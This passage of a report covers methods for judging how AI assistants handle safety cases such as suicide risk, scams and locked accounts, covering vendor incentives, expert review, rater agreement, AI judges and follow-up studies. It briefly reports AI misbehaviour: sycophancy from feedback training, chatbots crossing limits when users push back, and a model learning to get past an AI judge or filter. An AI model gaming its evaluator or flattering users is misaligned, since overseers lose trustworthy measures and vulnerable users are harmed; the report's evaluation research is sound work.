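- It would block a release over problems of behaviour, such as deception or personality, even when user trials looked good.
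- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would let volunteers try some models early.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

A few days before that account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company's remedy was to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Like a delayed survey, this remedy should catch some advice that users come to regret, but not harm to other people.

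Training on people's preferences doesn't always have such obvious effects. Anthropic's preference model, which also rewards honesty and harmlessness, did not favour disempowering replies. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the balance between signals matters. Thumbs ratings may do little damage as one signal among several, as long as another signal penalises answers that please people but harm them.

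### Paying for resolved conversations

A company that doesn't train a model can still create the same pressure through how it pays for one. Intercom, for example, charges $0.99 per resolution. For routine requests, this is fairer than charging for every message, because the vendor earns nothing from a chat that plainly fails. But a conversation can count as resolved when the customer says thanks or simply leaves.

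Suppose 1,000 customers ask a bank's assistant to lift a hold, and 50 of them are scam victims. The assistant's vendor charges $0.99 for each resolved chat and nothing for a chat that the assistant passes to a person. If the assistant lifts every hold, every customer leaves happy and the vendor earns $990. If it passes the 100 most suspicious cases to the fraud team, the vendor earns $891, giving up $99 to protect 50 people who might each have had £40,000 at stake.

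The bank saves that $99, but its fraud team now has 100 people to call, which takes 50 hours at half an hour each. A support manager with a target for the share of chats that never reach a human would have the same reason as the vendor to prefer the first assistant.

A bank also has a strong reason to prefer the second. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of this type of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, so the bank would lose far more from the scams than it saved on staff. It would probably notice the losses, and it could change the assistant or the vendor. The vendor wants to keep the contract, so it also has a reason to care about fraud.

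That correction depends on the harm costing the company money. When a student mentions suicidal thoughts, the vendor gets its fee if the student leaves with a helpline number. If the assistant passes the student to a trained person instead, the vendor earns nothing and the company has to pay that person. Neither the vendor nor the company is likely to hear what happens to the student afterwards unless somebody complains or sues.

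None of this proves that vendors tune their assistants to avoid handing dangerous cases to a person, but a company can remove the incentive by paying the same fee for a safety case whether the assistant closes it or passes it on. The vendor might then pass on too many cases, since it would earn the same fee for less work, so the company would need someone to read a sample of those chats and judge which ones needed a person.

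## Expert review of recorded cases

Unlike most customers, an expert reviewer knows how investment scams work, or what to ask someone who mentions suicide. A sound review has five parts:

1. The company samples recorded cases, including ones that nobody has complained about.
2. It writes down what an adequate response must contain for each type of case.
3. Two qualified people judge each case separately.
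4. A third person settles the cases on which they disagree.
5. None of the three sees the customer's rating or learns how the case turned out.

Researchers were doing much of this on telephone crisis lines two decades ago, with human helpers in place of chatbots.

### Silent monitoring of crisis calls

In 2003 and 2004, Mishara and colleagues silently listened to calls to US helplines. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reports the results for 1,431 crisis calls. Helpers did not ask 50.5% of the callers about suicidal thoughts. In 15.6% of calls, they fell below minimum standards, for instance by showing no empathy or respect. Four helpers told a caller to go ahead with suicide. The researchers twice started an emergency rescue themselves because the helper had not.

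The helpers also missed questions when they knew about the danger. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) describes 159 calls in which the helper knew that the caller was considering suicide and had chosen a method. The helper asked only 30 of these callers whether an attempt was already under way.

Yet by the end of the calls, 48.7% of callers seemed less helpless and 40% seemed more hopeful. Judging the lines by how callers felt when they hung up would have shown that the calls helped many people, but not that half the callers were never asked the most important question.

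A second study suggests that some callers who seemed safe were at risk. Researchers later reached 801 callers whom crisis centres had classed as not suicidal. Of these, 52 said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they rang, and 27 said they had told the helper.

These findings led the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the US network of crisis centres, to write common rules. Its *Suicide Risk Assessment Standards* (2007) require helpers to ask every caller about suicide and to do a full assessment if the caller says yes. The assessment covers the person's desire to die, their capability and intent to act, and anything that might hold them back, such as family ties.

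In 2014 another team monitored 241 calls to ten Californian crisis lines. Helpers asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls at centres in the Lifeline network and 52% at other centres. The network's rules may not explain the difference, since better-run centres may be more likely to join. But the monitoring let the network's managers see that helpers were still not asking in nearly a quarter of calls seven years after the rules came in.

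Hoffberg and colleagues consider both monitoring studies, like most research on crisis lines, to be at high risk of bias. This is a serious problem for judging whether the calls prevented suicides, but it matters less for counting how often helpers asked a question, because the observers could hear whether they did.

### Writing the criteria

The Lifeline rule works well as a criterion because two people listening to the same call will rarely disagree about whether the helper asked. "Handled the caller sensitively" would be much harder to apply. For the four cases at the start of this report, a company might ask reviewers questions like these:

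| Case | Did the assistant notice the danger? | Did it ask about it? | Did it act? | Was the next step true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student who mentions suicide | Did it respond to the remark before returning to the essay? | Did it ask directly about suicidal thoughts and present safety? | Did it offer a trained person? | Does the helpline number work in the student's country? |
| Locked email account | Did it consider that the person writing might be the stalker? | Did it ask for proof that a former partner couldn't supply? | Did it freeze changes to the account? | Will a specialist really reply by the day it promised? |
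| Payment hold | Did it recognise the signs of a scam? | Did it ask whether anyone had coached the customer? | Did it keep the hold? | Did the fraud team have a call booked? |
| Swelling power bank | Did it treat the heat as urgent? | Did it ask whether the power bank was still charging? | Did it tell her to stop charging it? | Does the returns service accept damaged batteries? |

Reviewers can answer most of the questions in the first three columns from the transcript. They need other records for the last column, because "someone from our fraud team will ring you within the hour" reads the same whether or not anyone has booked the call.

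Criteria usually need several drafts. RAND, a US research organisation, tested its monitoring form on taped crisis calls and simplified it before using it in California. *Identifying Staff Behaviors and Client Outcomes of High-Performing Staff*, a study of a helpline for homeless veterans, ended up with nine yes-or-no items, such as whether the responder gave inappropriate advice or put efficiency ahead of rapport.

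*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 criteria for chatbots that talk to teenagers, developed through 11 rounds of review with clinicians. Reviewers first decide whether a criterion applies to the conversation, so that a chat about exam stress doesn't earn a pass for handling an overdose well. They then mark the response as a pass, a partial pass or a fail.

The researchers then applied the criteria to 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. Telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager and instructing them to put safety first cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. But the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where these appeared. A single score would have hidden this lack of improvement.

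Reviewers also need to read the whole conversation. When a simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, the chatbots became about 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to cross the limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse. A reviewer who read only the first refusal would have passed many of those conversations.

Review criteria can be wrong, most obviously when they treat every refusal as safe. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, showed chatbot replies to 19 practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers and therapists. Many thought a bare refusal could do harm, because a child who had finally asked for help might conclude that none was available.

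They also found danger in replies with no forbidden content. In one example, a 14-year-old wanted gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and the chatbot supplied them. One practitioner said a child in that position probably wouldn't call a line with "sexual assault" in its name, even if it was the right one, because the child might not think of the relationship as violent.

Cha and colleagues call this the difference between surface-level safety, which means avoiding prohibited content, and practical safety, which means leaving the young person better off. Their evidence is opinions about invented exchanges of one message and one reply, which the researchers chose because they were ambiguous. This evidence can't show how often a refusal harms anyone, but it is a good reason to have people who do this work write the criteria, since a software team might never have thought about the name of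 the helpline.

### Why reviewers shouldn't just pick the better answer

Asking experts which of two answers they prefer is quicker than asking them to apply a page of criteria. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues compared the two methods in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026). On the platform they studied, clinicians see two AI answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them, and choose the better one. They also score answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness.

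Among 5,162 pairs with harmlessness scores, the clinician rated the preferred answer safer than the other in 54.0%, equally safe in 42.0%, and less safe in 4.0%. When clinicians saw a difference in safety, they preferred the safer answer about 93% of the time. That is a better record than the paper's title suggests, but the same clinician gave both judgements, so liking an answer may have raised its safety score.

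The bigger weakness of a preference is that it is only relative, so one answer wins even if both are dangerous. A company that compares two assistants this way can learn which one its experts prefer, but not how often either puts someone in danger.

Preferences also reflect qualities other than safety. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.59 against 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no help in predicting). The two groups of qualities overlap, since an answer that leaves out a warning is both less complete and less safe, so the comparison doesn't prove that the clinicians valued style over substance.

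The ranking of whole models was even less informative about safety. Clinicians gave the most preferred model a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most preferred. Calculated from the paper's table of 12 models, preference had almost no correlation with the harmlessness failure rate (about −0.06). The paper's chart gives a much stronger correlation, which the figures in the table do not support. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of pairs because there were only 12 models and they answered different mixes of questions.

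Reviewers should therefore score each criterion separately. If the company also wants to know which answer they liked, it can ask that afterwards.

### Hiding the rating and the outcome

A reviewer who knows that a customer lost £40,000 will find warning signs in the transcript that were much less obvious at the time. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. It would be unfair to judge the New Zealand bank that rang Joanna about her $5,000 payment this way, because nothing she told them pointed to a scam. Knowing the outcome can also make a reviewer too lenient. If the reviewer knows that the power bank never caught fire, advice to keep charging it may look like a small mistake.

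The rating can influence reviewers too. A busy reviewer who sees five stars may expect to find little wrong and read less carefully. If reviewers have seen the ratings, the company can't use their verdicts to test whether ratings reveal bad handling.

Even after the star rating and case notes are deleted, reviewers can sometimes learn from the chat itself how the case turned out or how the customer felt. A customer may come back a week later to say the money has gone, or may finish with three lines of thanks. The simplest remedy is to end the reviewer's copy at the assistant's last reply before the outcome became known. The company should also hide which assistant or version wrote the replies. Mock and colleagues did this, and also kept the clinicians from seeing one another's verdicts.

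If a record suggests that someone is in danger now, the reviewer should break the rules and raise the alarm, as the crisis-line researchers did twice. The company can leave that case out of its statistics.

### Choosing which cases to read

Companies tend to review cases that have already been flagged, for example by a complaint, a low rating, or software that detects worrying words or an angry tone. This finds failures quickly but gives a poor estimate of how many there are.

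Suppose a company has 10,000 recorded safety cases and its software flags 500 of them. Reviewers read 250 flagged cases and 250 unflagged ones, with both samples drawn at random:

| | All cases | Reviewed | Failures found | Failure rate | Failures implied in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 250 | 40 | 16% | 80 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 250 | 5 | 2% | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 45 | – | 270 |

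The reviewers found 45 failures in 500 cases (9%), which overstates the overall failure rate because half of the reviews came from a group that makes up only 5% of all cases. Scaling each group up to its real size gives 80 + 190 = 270 failures, or 2.7% of all cases.

About 70% of those failures are in the unflagged group. A flagged case is eight times as likely to be a failure, but there are 19 times as many unflagged cases. If the company had read only flagged cases, it would have found plenty to fix but missed most of the failures.

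The figure of 190 is rough because it is based on only five cases. The real number of failures in the unflagged group could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 440. The best way to narrow this range is to read more unflagged cases, though this is frustrating work because only one in 50 is a failure. A company that mostly wants examples to learn from should read flagged cases instead. Most companies need to do both, and should report the two sets of results separately.

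Small errors by reviewers also matter more when failures are rare. If reviewers wrongly fail 1% of adequate cases, about half of the apparent failures in the unflagged group will be mistakes. That is one reason to have a second person check every case.

An overall rate can also hide a type of case that the assistant nearly always gets wrong. On the platform that Elhassan and colleagues studied, clinicians judged 3.6% of answers about reproductive health harmful or inaccurate, compared with 89.9% of answers that involved reading heart traces. A bank whose assistant handles stolen cards well and investment scams badly needs to sample each type of case separately.

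All this assumes the company has already separated its safety cases from its ordinary chats, which is difficult. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It warns that with events this rare, even a very accurate detector may raise more false alarms than true ones. For example, if one conversation in 10,000 is a safety case, a detector that is right 99% of the time will flag 99 of the 100 safety cases in a million conversations, along with about 10,000 ordinary ones. Making the detector stricter would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more real cases, which reviewers would then never see.

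### How far experts agree

Two reviewers judge 200 cases:

| | Second reviewer: adequate | Second reviewer: inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: adequate** | 150 | 15 |
| **First reviewer: inadequate** | 15 | 20 |

The two reviewers agree on 170 cases, or 85%, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Each rates 82.5% of cases adequate. If they assigned those verdicts at random, both would say adequate in 68% of cases (0.825 × 0.825) and both would say inadequate in 3% (0.175 × 0.175), so they would agree 71% of the time.

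*Kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By the usual conventions, 0.48 is moderate agreement. The table shows 50 cases that at least one reviewer thought were inadequate, but the reviewers agreed on only 20 of them.

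The failure rate is 10% if the company counts only the cases that both reviewers failed, and 25% if it counts every case that either reviewer failed. The third reviewer's decisions will put the final rate between these two figures, so the company should also publish how often the first two reviewers agreed.

OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses to serious mental health situations, using written guides to ideal and undesired behaviour. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair. The equivalent kappa depends on how often they approved responses. It would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if they approved half, close to the example above, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they approved 80%.

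*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much worse agreement. After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for fair agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on attention disorders.

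These figures are low partly for a technical reason. The psychiatrists' average scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.2, so they thought most replies were fairly good. When replies are similar in quality, small differences in how strictly raters score can outweigh the differences between the replies.

But the psychiatrists also disagreed about what a good reply is. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another worried about replies so cold that the user would close the chat. The third gave most weight to the user's culture and circumstances, and wanted the chatbot to say that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for how well they kept to a chatbot's proper limits. The first psychiatrist was content if a reply suggested professional help, and usually scored the same replies higher.

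Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores produces a compromise that none of the experts believes in, and that better instructions would not remove the disagreement. The first point is convincing, but the second is only partly true. Anyone can check whether a reply said it came from an AI, so all three psychiatrists would probably agree on that if it were a yes-or-no question. They would still dispute whether a reply without that statement is inadequate. The company has to decide that before the review starts, preferably with advice from several kinds of expert, or the verdict will depend on who the third reviewer is.

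Some disagreements will remain. Among the practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed, one thought it could be very dangerous for a chatbot to tell a particular child to talk to their mother, while another endorsed the advice. Both could be right about different mothers, and they couldn't tell from the child's message what this mother was like. A company could mark such cases as contested and report them separately, instead of counting them as handled well or badly. It could also add a criterion for whether the assistant asked about the mother before giving the advice.

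Raters can reach high agreement when the criteria are narrow. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, and human raters who were not specialists themselves reached substantial agreement. People may find it easier to agree when they apply someone else's rule than when they use their own clinical judgement, but their agreement can't show that the rule is good.

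### AI judges

Human experts can read hundreds of conversations, but a large company may have millions. Many researchers therefore have a language model apply the criteria and compare its judgments with clinicians' judgments.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) describes an AI judge that scored simulated conversations between chatbots and users with conditions such as depression or mania. The researchers also collected 488 ratings of single exchanges from 27 clinicians. The judge's scores correlated with the clinicians' ratings at 0.49, while the clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated with each other at 0.41. The researchers conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinician.

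That reading is fair, but the clinicians agreed so little with one another that their agreement is an easy standard to beat. A consistent rater can match each of several inconsistent people better than they match one another. The AI judge was consistent. When the researchers had another company's model score whole conversations, its scores correlated with the judge's at 0.91. Two models that agree so closely may miss the same problems, so a second AI judge is a poor substitute for a human check. In the psychosis study, a panel of AI judges did slightly worse than a single one.

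A high overall agreement rate can also overstate how well an AI judge rates replies. In Mock and colleagues' study, ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, with three clinicians assigned to each. The AI judge matched the clinicians' majority verdict on 91% of the 612 items where at least two of them agreed. But most of those items concerned whether a criterion applied at all, which is often easy to tell. A chat about homework, for example, raises no question of medication. On the items where the criterion applied and the judge had to rate the reply, agreement was 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Researchers often treat anything below 0.67 as too unreliable to draw conclusions from. The judge was therefore weakest at rating replies, its most important task, and the study tested this on only 58 items.

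OpenAI uses both automated tests and clinician review. Its automated tests rated an updated GPT-5 as meeting the company's standards in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. Its clinicians found that the update gave 52% fewer undesired answers on that subject than GPT-4o. Both results show improvement, but they compare the update with different older models, so neither can confirm the size of the improvement found by the other.

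An AI judge is more useful for finding cases than for counting failures. In the earlier example, 270 of 10,000 cases (2.7%) were failures. Suppose a judge catches 90% of them and wrongly fails 5% of the adequate cases. It will flag 243 real failures and about 487 adequate cases, for an apparent failure rate of 7.3%. This is a better flag than the earlier one, and the same method applies. Human reviewers could read all 730 flagged cases and discard the false alarms, then read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

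The company should avoid evaluating the assistant with the same judge whose scores were used to train it, because the assistant might learn to get past the judge, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment got past an AI filter. Human reviewers who had no part in the training can at least notice if their verdicts begin to diverge from the judge's.

### Cost, privacy and the limits of a transcript

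If two people review each of the 500 cases in the sampling example, and a third reviews 15% of them, the work takes 1,075 readings. At 15 minutes each, that is about 270 hours of qualified people's time, while a satisfaction survey costs almost nothing to send. A company can save money by having one person read each case and a second person read a random fifth of them to measure agreement. It should still get a second opinion on every apparent failure, because it will act on those cases.

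Review also requires strangers to read what people wrote in a crisis. The company can remove names and account numbers, restrict access and delete the copies afterwards, but reviewers may need to know who lives in the house or who else has the password, and those details can identify someone. Asking the customer for permission can also be dangerous if an abusive partner reads their email.

Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by using invented conversations. Jafari et al. wrote their own messages, Cha et al. used synthetic ones, and Mock et al. and Weilnhammer et al. had language models play the users. The clinicians who checked the simulated users generally found them realistic. But real people in danger may be vaguer or leave after one message, so a company's own reviewers or AI judge may do worse on real cases than these studies suggest.

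Finally, even reviewers who are good at judging an assistant's reply may struggle to predict its effects. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. A reviewer can confirm that an assistant asked the student about suicide and gave the right helpline number, but the transcript usually ends before the student decides whether to ring it.

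## Finding out what happened afterwards

To learn whether the student rang the helpline, the company has to ask the student after the chat or look for a record of what happened. But the student might have done the same after a different answer, so the company also needs a comparison to tell whether the assistant made a difference.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting people again at set times | How they are and what they did | Many don't reply |
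| Linking cases to records | Whether a recorded event followed, such as a death or a second fraud | It misses anything nobody recorded |
| Randomly assigning versions of an assistant | Whether one version caused better outcomes | It can take many thousands of cases |
| Introducing a change in stages | Whether outcomes improved as each group got the change | Other things change over time too |

A strong study collects outcomes by contacting people or linking records, and compares them fairly through random assignment or staggered introduction.

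Crisis lines have tried all four, mostly with human helpers. Of the 33 studies that Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed, about half measured nothing after the call or chat ended, and only one had a low risk of bias. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the evidence for phone and text crisis lines still mainly covers short-term effects.

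### Contacting people again

Researchers in Quebec studied 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres and tried to find out how the callers were doing a week later. They got answers for 8.7% of the sample, or about 105 people. Of these, 69.2% were satisfied with the help, 42% had done what they had told the helper they would do, and 40.2% had not.

If those percentages cover the same people, at least 9% of them were satisfied but hadn't done what they said they would, since 69.2 and 40.2 add up to 109.4, and the overlap could be much larger. Breaking a plan isn't always a bad outcome, because someone who promised to ring a doctor may have talked to a sister instead. Nobody knows what happened to the other 1,100 or so callers.

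An American team reached about half of 1,617 callers, on average 13 days after the call. The callers they reached had been more overwhelmed and had received more referrals than those they didn't reach, so a company can't assume it knows which way its own follow-up is biased. A third of the callers whom helpers had referred to a mental health service had kept or made an appointment.

Follow-through also depends on things a helper can't control. In another US study, about 60% of insured callers used the mental health care they had been referred to, compared with 36% of the uninsured. A crisis line with more insured callers would seem better at persuading people to get help, even if it wasn't.

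Good follow-up needs fixed dates and an interviewer who doesn't know what help the person got. *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk* compared a therapy app with a similar-looking control app. The researchers planned interviews at seven points between 4 and 104 weeks, and the interviewers didn't know which app each patient had. Interviewers who knew might have expected patients with the therapy app to be better and interpreted vague answers that way.

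The timing of follow-up should depend on the danger. A week is probably long enough to learn whether the owner of the power bank stopped charging it. For suicide risk, the first weeks matter most. A Beijing hotline followed high-risk young callers for up to a year and found that, of those who attempted suicide during that time, 60% first did so within a month of the call. For investment fraud, a month may be too soon, because a customer who says that all is well may still believe in the investment.

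### How much the missing people could change

*Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the Beijing study, gives enough detail to work out how callers missing from follow-up could affect a result. The hotline had 2,000 callers in that age group who had a suicide plan for the next 72 hours, had attempted suicide in the past two weeks or were in the middle of an attempt. Counsellors tried to phone each of them after one day, one week, and one, three, six and 12 months. If nobody answered, they called up to three times that day and tried again on the next scheduled date.

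They never reached 344 of the callers. Of the 1,656 they reached at least once, 271 had attempted suicide and seven had died by suicide, a total of 278 (16.8%).

That figure describes all 2,000 callers only if the missing ones were like the rest. They probably weren't, since they had more often reported high suicidal intent during the first call. The table shows how the overall rate depends on what happened to the missing callers.

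| Assumption about the 344 missing callers | Callers who acted | Share of all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None of them acted | 278 | 13.9% |
| They acted as often as the others | 336 | 16.8% |
| They acted twice as often | 394 | 19.7% |
| All of them acted | 622 | 31.1% |

The true rate could be anywhere between 13.9% and 31.1%, though the two extremes are unlikely. Losing track of only 17% of callers is very good by the standards of this research.

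The true figure for the whole year could exceed even 31.1%, because a caller who answered once and then disappeared counts as reached. The researchers had a total of 8,045 months of follow-up. Even if all of it came from the 1,378 callers with no known attempt, they would average less than six months each, so the counsellors could have missed later attempts.

Callers in the study also rated their own distress and suicidal intent from 0 to 100 at the start and end of the first call. Those whose distress fell were about 39% less likely to act at any given time during follow-up, and those whose intent fell were about 44% less likely. So people's own answers during a conversation can help indicate how much danger they are in, when the question is about the danger and not the service. The call may not have caused the difference, though, because people in less serious trouble may be both easier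 to calm and safer afterwards.

### Linking cases to records

In *record linkage*, researchers match each case to a database using details such as a name and date of birth or an account number, so nobody has to answer a survey.

One team matched the medical files of 13,444 people who had called the US Veterans Crisis Line in 2010 and been referred for care. Within a week, 91% of those who had used the veterans' health system in the past five years went to a veterans' clinic or hospital in person, compared with 71% of those who hadn't used it. The files can't show why they went. Nine in ten of the callers were already patients in that system, and some would have had an appointment that week anyway. A visit also doesn't mean the caller was safe, and the analysis covered only 64% of the eligible referrals.

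A company can't usually see medical files, but it may already hold useful records of its own.

| Case | Records that could show the outcome | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment hold | Later payments to the same account, fraud claims | Money sent from another bank |
| Locked email account | Who finally proved ownership, further attempts to reset the password | What the stalker read before the account was frozen |
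| Swelling power bank | Returns, reports of fire or injury | Damage nobody reported |
| Student who mentions suicide | Hospital and death records, which the company doesn't hold | Attempts that never reached a hospital |

The bank can find out most easily, because it can check every payment hold after 30, 90 and 365 days without messaging anyone, including the holds of customers who gave no rating. It could then compare its star ratings with what happened to the money. To find out what happened to the student, the company would need help from a health service or a university with legal access to the records, and most support desks don't know their users' full names.

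### Why a helpline's users can have a high death rate

A Hong Kong telephone helpline for older people had 106,583 users between 2012 and 2015. Chan, Wong and Yip (2018), in *Exploring the use of telephone helpline pertaining to older adult suicide prevention*, compared their suicide rate with that of older people in general. The researchers matched users to the coroner's records by identity card number, so they didn't depend on anyone answering a follow-up call. Hoffberg and colleagues rated this the only study with a low risk of bias.

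Among men, the suicide rate was 86.3 per 100,000 users, compared with 32.6 in the general older population. Among women, it was 42.8, compared with 16.7. Both rates among users were about 2.6 times those in the general older population.

Confounding by indication applies here too. People often turn to a helpline because they are lonely, ill or desperate, so we can't conclude that the helpline drove them to suicide. The users at greatest risk lived alone or had a history of mental illness, and the risk was highest soon after they started using the service.

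To measure the helpline's effect, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have died without it. If their suicide rate would have been four times that of the general older population, a ratio of 2.6 would mean the helpline prevented about a third of the deaths. If the rate would have been 2.6 times as high, the helpline made no difference, and if it would have been twice as high, the helpline did harm. Because the ratio is consistent with all three possibilities, it is evidence that the users were at high risk, but not that the service hurt them.

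The same kind of comparison gave the opposite result in northern Italy. *Suicide among the elderly* (De Leo, Dello Buono and Dwyer, 2002) studied 18,641 older people who got an emergency alarm and two short phone calls a week from trained staff. Six of them died by suicide over 11 years, compared with about 21 expected from general population rates. Since 22% of the users had clinical depression, compared with 2% of the general older population, confounding by indication should have produced more deaths than expected.

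That makes the Italian result impressive, but like the one from Hong Kong, it lacks a comparison group of similar people without the service. Doctors and social workers chose whom to refer, and they may have sent the most suicidal patients to hospital instead. Also, more than a quarter of the predicted deaths came from the very high suicide rate assumed for divorced people, who made up under 2% of users. Leaving out divorced people gives about 15 predicted deaths, still well above six.

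A bank that compared customers of its fraud team with all its other customers would run into the same problem.

### Randomly assigning versions

Random assignment deals with confounding because chance determines who gets which version. With enough people, the groups will be about equally lonely, ill or gullible, even if nobody has measured those things.

The Veterans Crisis Line did this on a large scale with letters. Callers were randomly assigned to receive nine friendly cards over a year, signed by either a clinician or a fellow veteran. In *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024) compared the health records of 94,310 people. Within a year, 7.4% of those who got a veteran's cards had a recorded suicide attempt, as did 7.6% of those who got a clinician's. The plausible difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points in the clinicians'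 favour to 0.5 in the veterans', so the signature made little or no difference.

A company could compare two versions of an assistant in the same way. The difficulty is the number of people it needs. Suppose that 2% of safety cases now end badly and a new version might cut that to 1.5%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

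Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.015. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 10,800 people per version.

With groups of that size, the company would expect 216 bad outcomes under the old version and 162 under the new one, a difference of 54. Chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 19. With groups a tenth as large, the company would expect about 22 and 16, and a difference of six could easily be due to chance.

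| Fall in bad outcomes | People needed per version |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 2.5% | 900 |
| From 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| From 1% to 0.75% | 21,800 |

The required sample includes only people whose outcomes the company knows. If the company can't trace half of the people, it has to start with twice as many. At Quebec's response rate, it would need to start with about 124,000 people per version, and the answers would still come from an unusual minority. Everyone in the sample must also be from a safety case. If one conversation in 10,000 is a safety case, finding 21,600 of them would take 216 million conversations.

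Only the largest AI companies could run that trial, but a bank could realistically run a smaller one on payment holds, since it knows where the money went and a better explanation of the hold might have a large effect. If 5% of the customers who ask to lift a hold currently lose money to a scammer, the bank could detect a drop to 2.5% with 1,800 customers in total.

Rare outcomes are hard to measure even in careful trials. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, a 2026 review, found only one study that reported suicide deaths, and in that study nobody in either group died by suicide. Researchers therefore tend to count something more common, and the result can depend on what they choose. *The impact of a telephone hotline on suicide attempts and self-injurious behaviors* studied people with borderline personality disorder. Patients with access to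 the hotline averaged 0.41 suicide attempts in a year, compared with 1.18 for the others. But the share who made at least one attempt was nearly the same, at 28.9% and 30.6%. The hotline may have prevented repeated attempts without reducing the number of people who attempted suicide. A company should decide which of these outcomes it cares about before it sees the results.

Follow-up can also rely on an outcome that is too easy to count. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, researchers randomly assigned people to one of two web pages and counted how many used a link to the helpline. The new page did no better than the ordinary one (33.1% against 35.7%). Doubling the clicks would have been encouraging, but a click doesn't show that anyone talked to a counsellor or was safer the next day.

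### Introducing a change in stages

Sometimes a company can't assign individual customers to different versions. For example, if it retrains the fraud team that takes over from its assistant, the training will affect how the team handles every caller. The company can instead retrain one regional team at a time and compare the regions that have started with those still waiting, until every region has had the training.

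The US Lifeline network tested suicide intervention training for its counsellors. Crisis centres got the training in stages between 2008 and 2009, while researchers listened to 1,507 calls. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors were more likely to seem less depressed, less overwhelmed and less suicidal by the end of the call. The odds of seeming less suicidal were 1.74 times as high. But trained counsellors were no more likely to ask about suicide plans or earlier attempts, so a review based on those questions would have shown no improvement. This is strong evidence about the calls, but the researchers did not measure how callers were doing after they hung up.

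Changing everything on one day and comparing before with after is simpler but risky. Reger and colleagues also wanted to know whether getting any letters was better than getting none. Every eligible caller now got letters, so they had to compare these callers with earlier ones, and the pandemic had begun in between. They had planned to correct for that by comparing trends in the two groups, but the trends weren't similar enough. Suicide attempt rates were almost identical (7.7% with letters and 7.8% without), and people who got letters were more likely to use mental health care, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to the letters.

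A bank would face the same difficulty if a wave of investment scams began in the month it updated its assistant. If it introduced the update region by region, the wave would hit both the regions that had the update and those that didn't. The bank should choose the order at random, because managers may otherwise start with the region that has the best staff or the worst fraud. It also needs enough regions, because with only two or three, one unusual local scam could decide the result.

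### Trials that followed users of AI advice

The UK government's AI Security Institute has run one of the best follow-ups of AI advice so far. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers reached about 95% of them again two to three weeks later.

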